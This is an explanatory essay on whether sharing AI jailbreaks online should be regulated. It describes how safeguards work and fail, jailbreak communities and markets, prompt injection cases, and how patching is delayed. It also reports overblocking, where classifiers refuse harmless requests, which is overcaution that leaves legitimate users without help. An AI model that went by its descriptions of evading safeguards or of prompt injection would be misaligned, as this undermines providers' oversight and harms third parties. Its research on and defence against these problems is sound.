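# Should the online circulation of AI jailbreaks be regulated? Free expression and AI security

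## What a jailbreak is and what a rule on sharing it would cover

An AI jailbreak is an input, or a way of composing inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its provider has tried to make it refuse. The provider is the company that runs the model as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. The word comes from mobile phones. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, owners of Apple devices "jailbroke" them to install software from outside Apple's store. Those owners were unlocking devices they had bought, whereas someone who jailbreaks an AI model usually unlocks a service running on another company's computers and may get working code for a cyberattack.

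People share jailbreaks openly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests commercial models with a set of techniques meant to be representative, most of them taken from published papers, public code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. Whether the law or anyone else should restrict this sharing depends a good deal on what people share and how the bypassed safeguards work.

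### How a provider makes a model refuse

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After that stage it can perform many tasks, but it has not been trained to refuse any request. The provider then adds layers of safeguards. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes how each layer works.

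Developers start with refusal training, in which they train the model further on dangerous requests paired with the refusals they want. They then have people compare alternative answers, or have another AI model judge them against written principles, and reward the model for the preferred kind. This changes how the model tends to respond but doesn't remove its underlying knowledge. Later training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusal training.

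Classifiers are separate models that screen the user's requests or the main model's answers for dangerous content. Some analyze the text itself. Others, called probes, use less computing power and analyze the main model's internal calculations while it generates an answer. When a classifier flags an exchange, the provider's system can withhold the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

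Account checks determine which version of the model each customer gets. For example, a provider might verify that a customer is a medical researcher and then relax the restrictions on discussing pathogens. Monitoring happens afterwards, when the provider searches stored logs for patterns that the classifiers missed. Keeping these logs somewhat reduces the privacy of everyone whose conversations it stores. In severe cases, the provider may go to the police.

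All of these layers let some harmful requests through and stop some harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this frustrates users with legitimate work to do. For example, a programmer with an innocent question about a software flaw may be blocked by a classifier meant to stop attackers.

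### Why a jailbreak can get through

Conventional software can keep its instructions separate from the data it works on, but a language model receives both the provider's rules and the user's message as text, and uses all of it to compute what is most likely to come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an old attack on databases, in which a database executes words typed into a web form as if they were a command. He points out that programmers could fix the database problem at its root because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a repair can enforce that difference. A language model makes no such distinction for a repair to enforce.

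Providers train their models to give some text more weight. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) first, followed by the user's message, earlier conversation, and material that the model has fetched with a tool. But training only makes the model tend to follow this ranking, and the model still has to work out from context which words are instructions.

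The model also learns the line between allowed and forbidden requests, by generalising from training examples of both. More and better examples make the line more accurate, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that no model generalises perfectly and that the boundary therefore stays exploitable. A model can allow a dangerous request that comes in an unusual form. Classifiers are learned models too, so they are also inexact, but adding them forces an attacker to get past several safeguards at once. That is much harder than getting past one, though still possible in principle.

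Safeguards can still make a difference. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against four leading models in July 2026 and found many working jailbreaks for two of them but no broadly reusable ones for the other two. Anthropic says a fully jailbreak-proof model is "probably impossible" but that good safeguards make serious jailbreaks rare and expensive to find. This matters for any rule on sharing, because a rule that gives developers time for repairs is worth having only if repairs do some good.

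### Kinds of jailbreak

An early example, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), was a block of text that ChatGPT's first users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. It was a universal jailbreak, meaning it could be reused on many different forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few. Xander Davies, who leads a team that tests the safeguards of most of the large AI companies, describes a universal jailbreak in *State of Jailbreaks* as a recipe that consistently yields accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a serious project would need, not just one embarrassing answer.

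Definitions of a "universal jailbreak" differ. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Timm and colleagues, using FAR.AI's test, call one universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the forbidden requests in a single field, such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak that opened up only chemistry would be universal by FAR.AI's test, but CNAS would rate it below one that worked in several fields. A legislator who used the term in a statute would have to choose between these definitions.

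Jailbreaks also differ in how long they last within a conversation. Some produce a single answer, while others hold through a long session in which the model works as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps on its own. The second kind is harder to achieve. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed hours to build a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to agent work. Agent jailbreaks also have greater consequences, because an agent connected to a company's databases may act on them, whereas a chatbot can only supply text. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, passes on Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by such consequences and not by the cleverness of the technique.

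Prompt injection is a related problem that is often also called jailbreaking. An outsider hides hostile instructions in material the model will read for someone else. In David C's example, a job applicant puts invisible text into a CV, and the recruiter's AI system follows it as an instruction to approve the candidate. The victim is the recruiter, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get past the safeguards and any victim is usually a third party outside the conversation. Both exploit much the same technical weakness, but the wrong is different, so a law drafted for one would fit the other badly. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is also not a jailbreak in the sense that matters here. Anthropic excludes it from its severity ratings and publishes its own system prompts.

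### Closed and open-weight models

Everything so far assumes a closed model, one that stays on the provider's servers. The provider can patch a closed model by changing its safeguards so that a known jailbreak stops working, and the change reaches every user. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. Its maker cannot patch the copies, and whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers or train the refusals away. IISD, a policy institute, reported from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

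A jailbreak for an open-weight model can therefore work indefinitely. It is also less valuable, because its user could have removed the safeguards by other means, so restricting its circulation would protect rather little. The case for restriction rests mainly on closed models that can do what open ones cannot. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts their lead at less than a year. That is still long compared with the time a patch might take, so keeping a jailbreak of the best closed model secret can be worthwhile even if the same ability becomes freely available later.

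### What people actually circulate

"Sharing a jailbreak" covers at least five acts. Suppose a researcher, Ines, finds a way of phrasing requests that makes a model from an invented provider, Larkspur, write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Ines could post a screenshot of the model's answer with the code blacked out. Readers learn that Larkspur's safeguards failed, which is news and a fair basis for criticism, and they cannot repeat the feat. (If Ines leaves the code legible, the danger lies in the code, and no patch to the model will call it back.)

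A general description of the technique reveals more. Ines might explain that Larkspur's classifier examines one type of input less strictly than another. Other providers can then check whether they have the same weakness, and people who study jailbreaks learn something. The description also gives a skilled attacker a head start, though it is almost no help to a novice.

A novice with the ready-to-paste prompt only has to copy it, add a request and press enter. But the prompt also has expressive value as proof. Other researchers can test Ines's claim more easily with the prompt than with a description, and Larkspur can no longer dismiss the report.

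A program could automate the whole process by wrapping any request in the jailbreak, sending it and trying variations until one succeeds. Its user would not need to understand the method, and a small patch may not stop the program. Honest testers need such programs too, and FAR.AI built one to compare the four models.

Finally, Ines could sell access. The customer types a request into a box, pays, and receives the ransomware without seeing the prompt. The seller conveys hardly any ideas to the buyer and has good reason to hide the method from Larkspur. Criminal markets already sell something similar. Deutschlandfunk mentions "freed" models on the darknet that write fraudulent emails and malicious code on command, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* refers to underground marketplaces selling ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack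 requires. Some of these products may be open-weight models with the refusals removed, which a rule on sharing jailbreaks would not cover.

From the screenshot to the paid service, the material becomes more useful to criminals, and a smaller share of it is argument, reporting or teaching. A law could draw a line along this range, most obviously just before the ready-to-paste prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) draw theirs at about that point in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They would let providers require researchers to keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, provided that researchers may describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed.

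In its first days, a jailbreak prompt is more dangerous than the idea behind it, but the idea lasts longer. Timm and colleagues expected public prompts to work poorly if copied word for word, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they expressed the underlying ideas in new wording. A ban on sharing prompts would leave the ideas in circulation, and extending it to ideas would cover a large part of the research literature.

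A jailbreak's risk depends only partly on its form. It also depends heavily on capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. If a free model writes ransomware just as well as Larkspur's, even the pasted prompt gives an attacker little. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, puts any jailbreak with no capability gain in the lowest class, whatever its other features. It gives a technique that is already public the full score for discoverability. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a similar scheme, which the Frontier Model Forum adopted in November and is taking comments on until December 21, 2026. On both scales, publication can make a jailbreak more severe only if it offers some capability gain. A legal rule that ignored capability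 gain would punish people for exposing trivial flaws as well as grave ones.

### What "regulate" can mean

People who call for regulation, or against it, often have different instruments in mind:

- A criminal offence of publishing or selling jailbreaks, perhaps limited to those who intend to help a crime.
- Civil liability. A victim of misuse might sue the person who posted the jailbreak, or might sue the provider for weak safeguards.
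- Platform rules, under which a social network, code host or chat service removes jailbreaks, by its own choice or because a statute requires it.
- Duties on providers to accept reports from outsiders, repair serious flaws within a set time and publish figures on how they did.
- Disclosure deadlines. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date.
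- Private contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of weapons-related jailbreaks on condition of secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that Anthropic's terms cover even flaws it has already repaired.
- Government action against the model itself, as when a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

Only some of these restrict speech. The duties on providers restrict nobody who posts anything, and a disclosure deadline postpones publication without forbidding it.

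All of them deal with the exposure window, the time between a jailbreak becoming available to attackers and its patch taking effect. The central question is who should bear the burden of that window. If Ines may publish at once, it falls on anyone an attacker harms before Larkspur reacts. If the law makes Ines wait, Ines shares it with Larkspur's business customers, who keep relying on safeguards they don't know are broken, and with rival providers that have the same flaw. A duty to repair within days shifts the burden to Larkspur and to users whose harmless requests are blocked by hasty, overcautious classifiers. Withdrawing the model shifts it to every user.

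The window may also open before publication. A criminal may have found the same jailbreak weeks before Ines did, or bought it from someone who chose to sell it rather than report it. In that case, her silence protects nobody, and a public post may shorten the danger by forcing a quick repair. Ines usually cannot know whether a criminal already has the jailbreak, and a legislator writing a general rule knows even less.

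## Observing the communities where jailbreaks spread

Researchers' counts from the communities where people trade jailbreaks give some idea of how many people post them, how fast prompts spread and how much of the trade is hidden. The most thorough count is also the oldest, covering 2023, when ChatGPT was new and models were far weaker than today's.

### The 2023 survey

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three discussion boards on Reddit, six servers on Discord (a chat service whose communities, called servers, people join by invitation link), three websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks.

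They identified these mostly by the posters' own labels. On Reddit, they took posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" and the prompts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. For Discord, they searched a public directory for servers matching "ChatGPT", checked the 20 largest and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. Three people then independently classified a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

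This method captures posts that are public or nearly public. It misses direct messages, servers outside the directory, Telegram groups and criminal forums, and researchers can't estimate from the data how much is missing.

Most of the posters were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (78.7%) did so only once. At the other end, 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The busiest, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. At nine apiece, the 28 persistent accounts produced perhaps 250 of the 1,405 prompts, so a rule that deterred only the enthusiasts would leave most of the supply in place. (These are accounts, not people. Someone who posted on both Reddit and Discord counts twice, and someone who only copied prompts doesn't count at all.)

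Most jailbreaks did not spread far. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families by how much wording they shared. Around 91% of the families had fewer than nine members, and on average these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Popularity was an imperfect guide to effectiveness, although Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy what works. When they tested 129 prompts from the small families on GPT-3.5, 16 got answers to more than 95% of the forbidden questions.

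A successful prompt usually started on Reddit or Discord and appeared on the collection websites an average of 23 days later. The DAN family, for instance, first appeared on one Reddit board on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other boards and Discord about a month later. A provider that read Reddit every day would often have had some weeks before a prompt reached the websites. The measured lag depends on where the researchers looked, because if a prompt started on a private server, their records would begin on the day it leaked.

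In the survey, five prompts got both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer at least 95% of the forbidden questions, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. That figure measures how long the text stayed online, not how long the prompt worked. The tests used model versions from March 2023, and a version of GPT-3.5 released that November resisted most of the well-known prompts.

Many of the 2023 "jailbreaks" were also narrower than the word suggests. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) examined 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks in the data released by Shen and colleagues, a larger set than the 1,405 in Shen's paper. Only about a third were universal jailbreaks. Another 1,036 were role-play scripts for a single purpose, often long stories meant to draw sexual content out of a model, and all of these came from one website, FlowGPT. One of the Shen survey's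 best-known findings is that websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks from September 2023. FlowGPT was the largest of those websites, so part of the apparent migration to websites may have been a fashion for erotic role-play. The figure of 1,405 is therefore a poor guide for legislators to the number of dangerous tools in circulation.

### How one find becomes a common tool

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024, is a simple example of how jailbreaks spread. According to Piet and colleagues, anyone could upload a prompt, which appeared on the site after a brief check. Members voted prompts up if they worked and down if they failed, and could change their votes later. The site ranked prompts by net votes. Each universal prompt had a marked gap for the user's own request, so a visitor only had to copy the top entry and fill in the gap.

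Voting let several thousand strangers share the work of testing dozens of prompts. Most visitors couldn't have done this alone, because it takes time and some judgement about whether an answer is any good. Votes could change, so a prompt could also, in principle, fall in the ranking after the provider patched it. Although the site was well known, Shen and colleagues counted only 79 prompts on it.

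Piet and colleagues reconstructed the site's history from 188 archived copies made between February and December 2023, and kept 76 prompts that fitted their criteria. To estimate which prompts people were using on a given day, they modeled two kinds of user. A novice picks at random, with a probability proportional to each prompt's net votes, and so tends to choose a famous one. An experienced user follows the news and picks in proportion to how fast each prompt is gaining votes. In the simulation, a handful of prompts accounted for a large share of each day's use, and the leading prompts changed over the year. This is a plausible model rather than an observation of use, because votes measure approval and nobody recorded what visitors did after copying a prompt.

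The same data suggest that most new jailbreaks were variations on earlier ones. Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of jailbreaks and never updated it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A provider would care about that decline, but the classifier should have worsened much faster if the community had been inventing fundamentally new techniques every week. OpenAI also had free access to the ranked list that novices used.

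Researchers have since begun collecting jailbreaks on a large scale. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, includes a public dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. This total isn't comparable with the 2023 figure of 1,405 because some of the sources are attack methods rather than people's posts. Nor does a prompt's inclusion mean that it works on any current model. Still, public collections like this complicate any plan to take jailbreaks out of circulation. JailbreakChat is gone, for example, but its prompts survive in web archives and research collections.

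Taking part in these communities is also weak evidence of a person's intentions. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) brings together 2.2 million conversations with chatbots, including some from hacker conferences and from a site where users showed off their wildest exchanges. The researchers read a sample from those sources and found that most were general-knowledge questions or attempts to see what the system could do. The complexity of jailbreak attempts also overlapped heavily with that of ordinary conversations. However, the study separated the two with an automatic score for toxic language, a crude method that could class a polite request for help with a nerve agent as normal.

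### Newer measurements

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) also collected jailbreak prompts, using automated tools on Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub, where programmers publish code. They collected from January to May 2025 and had 198 prompts after removing duplicates. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, GitHub 18% and the forums 8%, so X appears to have supplied none. They then rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewritten versions on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. The rate was 2.8% for prompts from Discord and 1.3% for those from GitHub.

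In 2023 the prompts from the large families succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-3.5, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% because the two measure different things. Many of the 71 rewritings probably spoiled a prompt that would otherwise have worked, while a real attacker keeps the one version that succeeds. Gasmi and colleagues also give success rates of 11% and 17% in a separate analysis of about 22,000 tests, which are hard to reconcile with the 2%. Public jailbreaks had very likely become less effective by 2025, but these data don't show by how much.

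None of the 198 prompts counted as high-risk on the scale that Gasmi and colleagues devised, and they infer that the most dangerous techniques are not shared publicly. That may be right, but the result would be the same if few such techniques existed. They collected data only once and only from public channels in English, so they could neither observe private channels nor measure how fast anything spread.

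Jailbreaks also spread through groups that formed for other reasons. In *Say it's only fictional*, Molas and Lopes (2024) monitored dozens of far-right groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit from late 2023 to the summer of 2024. In 337 relevant messages and images, they found users teaching one another how to get around AI safeguards to produce hateful pictures, songs and text. Because they chose the groups for their politics, their findings don't show how common this is among jailbreakers in general. But these users didn't need a dedicated jailbreak forum, so closing one would hardly have affected them.

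The best evidence on criminal forums comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which keeps an archive of more than 100 million underground posts. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas drew 97,895 AI-related discussions from the archive, dated November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 of them closely and later added material up to July 2026.

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. Some were repackaged versions of existing systems. When one much-publicised product closed, its self-described developers conceded that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2023 investigation in which 212 jailbreak services ran on eight underlying systems. So many services can end up selling the same free prompt.

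As interest in these products faded, forum users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models directly. After late 2024, Hughes and colleagues found mostly frustration among them. Working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Users began sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models instead, which keep working, although the models are slower and less capable. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

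A working life of days would be a large change from 2023 and would affect how useful any disclosure deadline is. If a public jailbreak of a closed model stops working within a week anyway, a rule that delays publication by three months protects mainly against jailbreaks that would have lasted longer. However, the evidence is weak because it consists of forum users' complaints, and users whose jailbreaks still work have good reason to say nothing. The study also concerns the ordinary cybercrime underground, where organised gangs and intelligence services don't discuss their methods.

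Security companies describe a busier market. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that a Telegram seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, and that a forum user said Telegram channels and bots sold prompts cheaply. On another forum, a Russian-speaking user announced a bypass of Claude Fable 5 the day after its release and posted the complete file with explanations. ZeroFox found no offers for Fable 5 on Telegram. It presents all of these as claims and describes no test of any of them, so they are useful as leads but don't show that the jailbreaks worked. Sellers in such places often cheat their customers, and a company that sells protection from online threats has little reason to understate them.

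### What platforms did in December 2025

When Shen and colleagues collected their data, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members. It had more than 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit shut it down. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported on December 18 that the members had received no warning. Visitors found a notice that the community had violated Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb describes as usually covering interference with the normal use of Reddit. Rule 8 is a platform-wide rule enforced by Reddit's own administrators, not a rule of the individual community, so the company made the decision itself.

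The rule is an odd fit, because a prompt aimed at ChatGPT doesn't obviously interfere with Reddit. PiunikaWeb reports speculation that jailbreak text might cause trouble for Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies. *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a post on the opinion blog RoboRhythms, criticizes Reddit for identifying no specific harm. It is therefore unclear whether Reddit objected to jailbreaks themselves or to something specific that members had done, so other communities can't easily learn from this case how to stay within the rules.

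X changed its terms in the same week. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated December 16, announced new terms effective January 15, 2026. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compared them with the 2024 version and found that the list of misuse now also covers attempts to get around the platform's controls, including by jailbreaking, prompt engineering or injection.

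PiunikaWeb describes the clause as part of an apparently coordinated effort by the major platforms to shut down jailbreaking. The timing suggests coordination, but there is little other evidence for it, and the clause appears narrower than that. It concerns attempts to defeat X's own controls, which would include those on its chatbot, Grok. Someone who posts a ChatGPT jailbreak on X bypasses none of X's controls. Only Reddit clearly restricted publication, by removing a place where people shared jailbreaks, while X mainly forbade its customers to use them on X.

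### Whether removal drives jailbreaks into private channels

Critics argue that such removals only move the sharing somewhere harder to watch. RoboRhythms makes this argument about the Reddit ban but offers no data. PiunikaWeb wrote within hours of the ban that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no figures either. Nobody appears to have properly counted where the 229,000 members went, and many may have lost interest.

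Other bans give some indication of whether people move elsewhere. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examines what happened on Voat, a smaller rival site, after Reddit expelled some of its communities. Activity rose sharply even on Voat's video game board, and the tone there stayed more toxic afterwards. So at least some people move after a ban, and they can change the communities they join.

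*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines what happened to services that knock websites offline for a fee after an international police operation against them. Discord often banned the services' channels quickly. They had far more subscribers on Telegram, which was probably their main means of communication. The researchers could still follow them there because messages in the channels were generally public. Sellers have to remain findable to attract customers, which limits how far they can retreat from public view. Hobbyists who swap prompts among friends don't have this constraint, and they have no servers for the police to seize, so a jailbreak community can move more easily than an attack service can.

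The most direct evidence is in the 2023 survey by Shen and colleagues. One family of prompts, which they call "Anarchy", began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and think the delay may have been deliberate.

This supports part of the displacement argument. The users evidently believed that publicity shortens a jailbreak's life, and if they were right, pushing sharing into private channels would make jailbreaks last longer. But they were already keeping the prompts private in 2023, when there was no ban and Reddit's jailbreak board was open to everyone, so leaving public forums alone would not have brought their prompts into view. Secrecy also slowed the spread a great deal. "Anarchy" reached the websites after 109 days, nearly five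 times the usual lag, and until then their visitors, many of them presumably novices, went without it.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects can oppose each other. Suppose 5,000 people use a public jailbreak for a week before the provider patches it, for a total of 35,000 person-days of use. If 50 people instead keep the same jailbreak private and use it for four months, the total is about 6,000. By this measure, keeping the jailbreak private is much safer, but the measure treats all users alike. Many of the 5,000 probably want rude jokes or forbidden fiction, while the 50 could be a fraud gang. A removal policy works best against harms that many unskilled people could cause, and worst against a few capable people who can keep a secret. None of the surveys establishes which group would mostly use a given jailbreak.

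Removing jailbreak posts also hinders the provider's monitoring less than critics tend to claim. Anyone who uses a jailbreak on a closed model has to send it to the provider's computers, where classifiers and searches of stored logs may catch it, wherever they got it. The provider loses the early warning that a public post gives, and the explanation of the technique that often comes with it. Rival providers, outside researchers and journalists lose more, because they have no access to those logs and may never learn that the safeguards failed.

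## Tests of safeguards and why patches come late

Once a provider has spotted a jailbreak, whether on Discord or in its own logs, patching it takes time largely because the patch must stop variants of the prompt without blocking legitimate customers. Blocking only the exact prompt is easy but does little good, because the next user can change a few words.

### From report to patch

Suppose Ines, the researcher who got Larkspur's model to write ransomware, now tells the company. Outsiders can't say very precisely how long the fix will take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies set their own timetables for fixes and don't let the public see how quickly they respond. The durations below are therefore estimates from a few known cases and some experiments.

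Larkspur first has to learn about the problem. Ines may write to the company, a stranger may post the prompt, or Larkspur's monitoring may flag an odd conversation. This can take minutes or months. It takes longer if the company has no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, and most companies don't have one.

Its engineers then try to reproduce the jailbreak. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they run the prompt repeatedly with different forbidden requests to find out whether Ines has a universal jailbreak or a prompt that worked once by chance. A few hours should be enough for these tests.

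A developer also has to decide how urgent the repair is. Besides capability gain and discoverability, Anthropic's draft severity scale scores how many tasks the jailbreak works on and how easy it is to use. Staff may not lower the total score, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak exploits something so basic that it can't be repaired quickly. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures against the worst class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, while less severe ones presumably have to wait.

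Next, the engineers gather reworded copies of the jailbreak from forums and logs, or have a language model write more, which again takes hours. They then retrain the classifier on these variants and a large set of harmless requests, so that it learns to tell them apart.

Before release, engineers count how many harmless requests the new version blocks. One way is to run it silently on real traffic and record what it would have blocked, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did at Anthropic for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If it blocks too many, the engineers revise the training data and test again. A few rounds of this can take weeks, though the release itself is quick.

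Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still stopped dangerous requests. The work took several weeks and reduced by about 85% the number of biology questions that the system passed to a weaker model. Only the retraining depends mainly on computing time, while much of the other work involves people deciding which questions to block.

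Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the government's export-control order less than three weeks after the order. Small corrections can be much faster. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist recounts that Fable 5 passed his question "What is protein?" to a weaker model the day after the launch, but answered it normally within days. This change loosened a safeguard, but tightening one involves similar work.

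Larkspur could instead train the main model to refuse the new jailbreak, but that would take months. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its refusal training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier can be much smaller. Theirs had about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and they trained it on a single processor. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, likewise contrasts the heavy labelling work that refusal training requires with the small classifiers that Anthropic could deliver quickly.

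Changing the main model is also riskier than updating a classifier. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* that frequent retraining can make a model lose abilities. Larkspur would have to retest everything its customers use the model for. A classifier only decides what to block, so if an update goes wrong, engineers can restore the old version.

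### The price of a wrong block

A classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the provider chooses the threshold score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests. The share of harmless requests blocked is called the false positive rate.

If Larkspur receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a 0.1% error rate means it wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. Suppose that customers also send 1,000 jailbreaks that day and the classifier catches nearly all of them. Roughly ten of every eleven blocked requests are then harmless, because jailbreaks are so rare that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

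Catching the last few jailbreaks means blocking many more harmless requests. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained once and did not update caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 98% at a rate of 1%. At Larkspur, accepting the higher rate would stop 22 more of the day's 1,000 jailbreaks but block another 90,000 harmless requests. A provider might reasonably accept that trade-off to prevent help with biological weapons, but not to prevent phishing emails.

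Better classifiers reduce the drawbacks of safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its practical use. Their new version flagged 0.05%. Out of 10 million requests, the earlier version would block 38,000 and the new one 5,000, although both figures include some requests that deserved blocking. The lower rate matters for security as well as convenience, because a provider is more likely to keep a safeguard on if customers hardly notice it.

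A hurried patch tends to catch harmless requests too. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the June 2026 incident blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. An Anthropic spokesperson, discussing a different set of safeguards, told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

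When Fable 5 blocks a user's request, a weaker model answers instead, which is milder than an outright refusal but can still do damage. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. Overblocking can therefore hinder the outside testers whose work might improve the safeguards.

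Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the successor model, Fable 5.1. Part of the improvement comes from a rule change that lets customers use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. As a result, some requests that used to be false positives are now allowed.

### How fast a detector goes stale

A provider that never updated its classifier would gradually miss more jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on human labels for only the first month of their data and then left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose to 5.5% in nine months. The data consisted of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from real chatbot users.

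They then retrained another copy every week on that week's examples, using its own labels of "jailbreak" or "harmless". No human checked the labels. Over the whole period, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Human labels for every example would have done no better.

This result is surprising because a missed jailbreak enters the training data as harmless, which should train the detector to miss later ones too. The method worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could recognise most of each week's new prompts from its earlier training. However, with only one week of initial human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

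The results on this dataset probably overstate how well the method works. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks reuse the 76 prompts on the JailbreakChat website with different forbidden requests, so the detector was repeatedly tested on wording it had already processed. All the jailbreaks are from 2023, written by hand and contained in a single message. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, which may be fair for a novice pasting a famous prompt but not for a determined criminal.

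The tests included two kinds of computer-generated attack that were missing from the training data. Among attempts that drew a harmful answer, the self-training detector caught only 14% of one kind and 10% of the other, while a second tool caught 79% and 51%. The second tool takes a request that has already produced a harmful answer, replaces the forbidden question with ten others and counts how many kinds of harmful answer come back. It tests what a prompt does, so new wording is less of an obstacle. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, which is too many for automatic blocking, but its results could help human analysts decide where to look and provide new examples for the main detector.

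### OpenAI's update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of a real update by running 55 jailbreak prompts from the largest families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. On average, the prompts got answers to 69% of forbidden questions on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. By November, 70.9% of the prompts had a success rate below 10%, including some that had been among the most effective. The June result matters for the exposure window because prompts that had been circulating since the spring or earlier still worked almost as well, at least against the versions that OpenAI offered to software developers.

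The November version refused the old jailbreak prompts even when Shen and colleagues attached a question as harmless as "what is 1 + 1". When they asked the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, it answered about 42% of them, much as before. That figure is high partly because the questions covered matters such as legal and financial advice. The update apparently made the system recognise the jailbreaks but did little to change how it handled the forbidden questions. This is an inference, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the safeguard worked.

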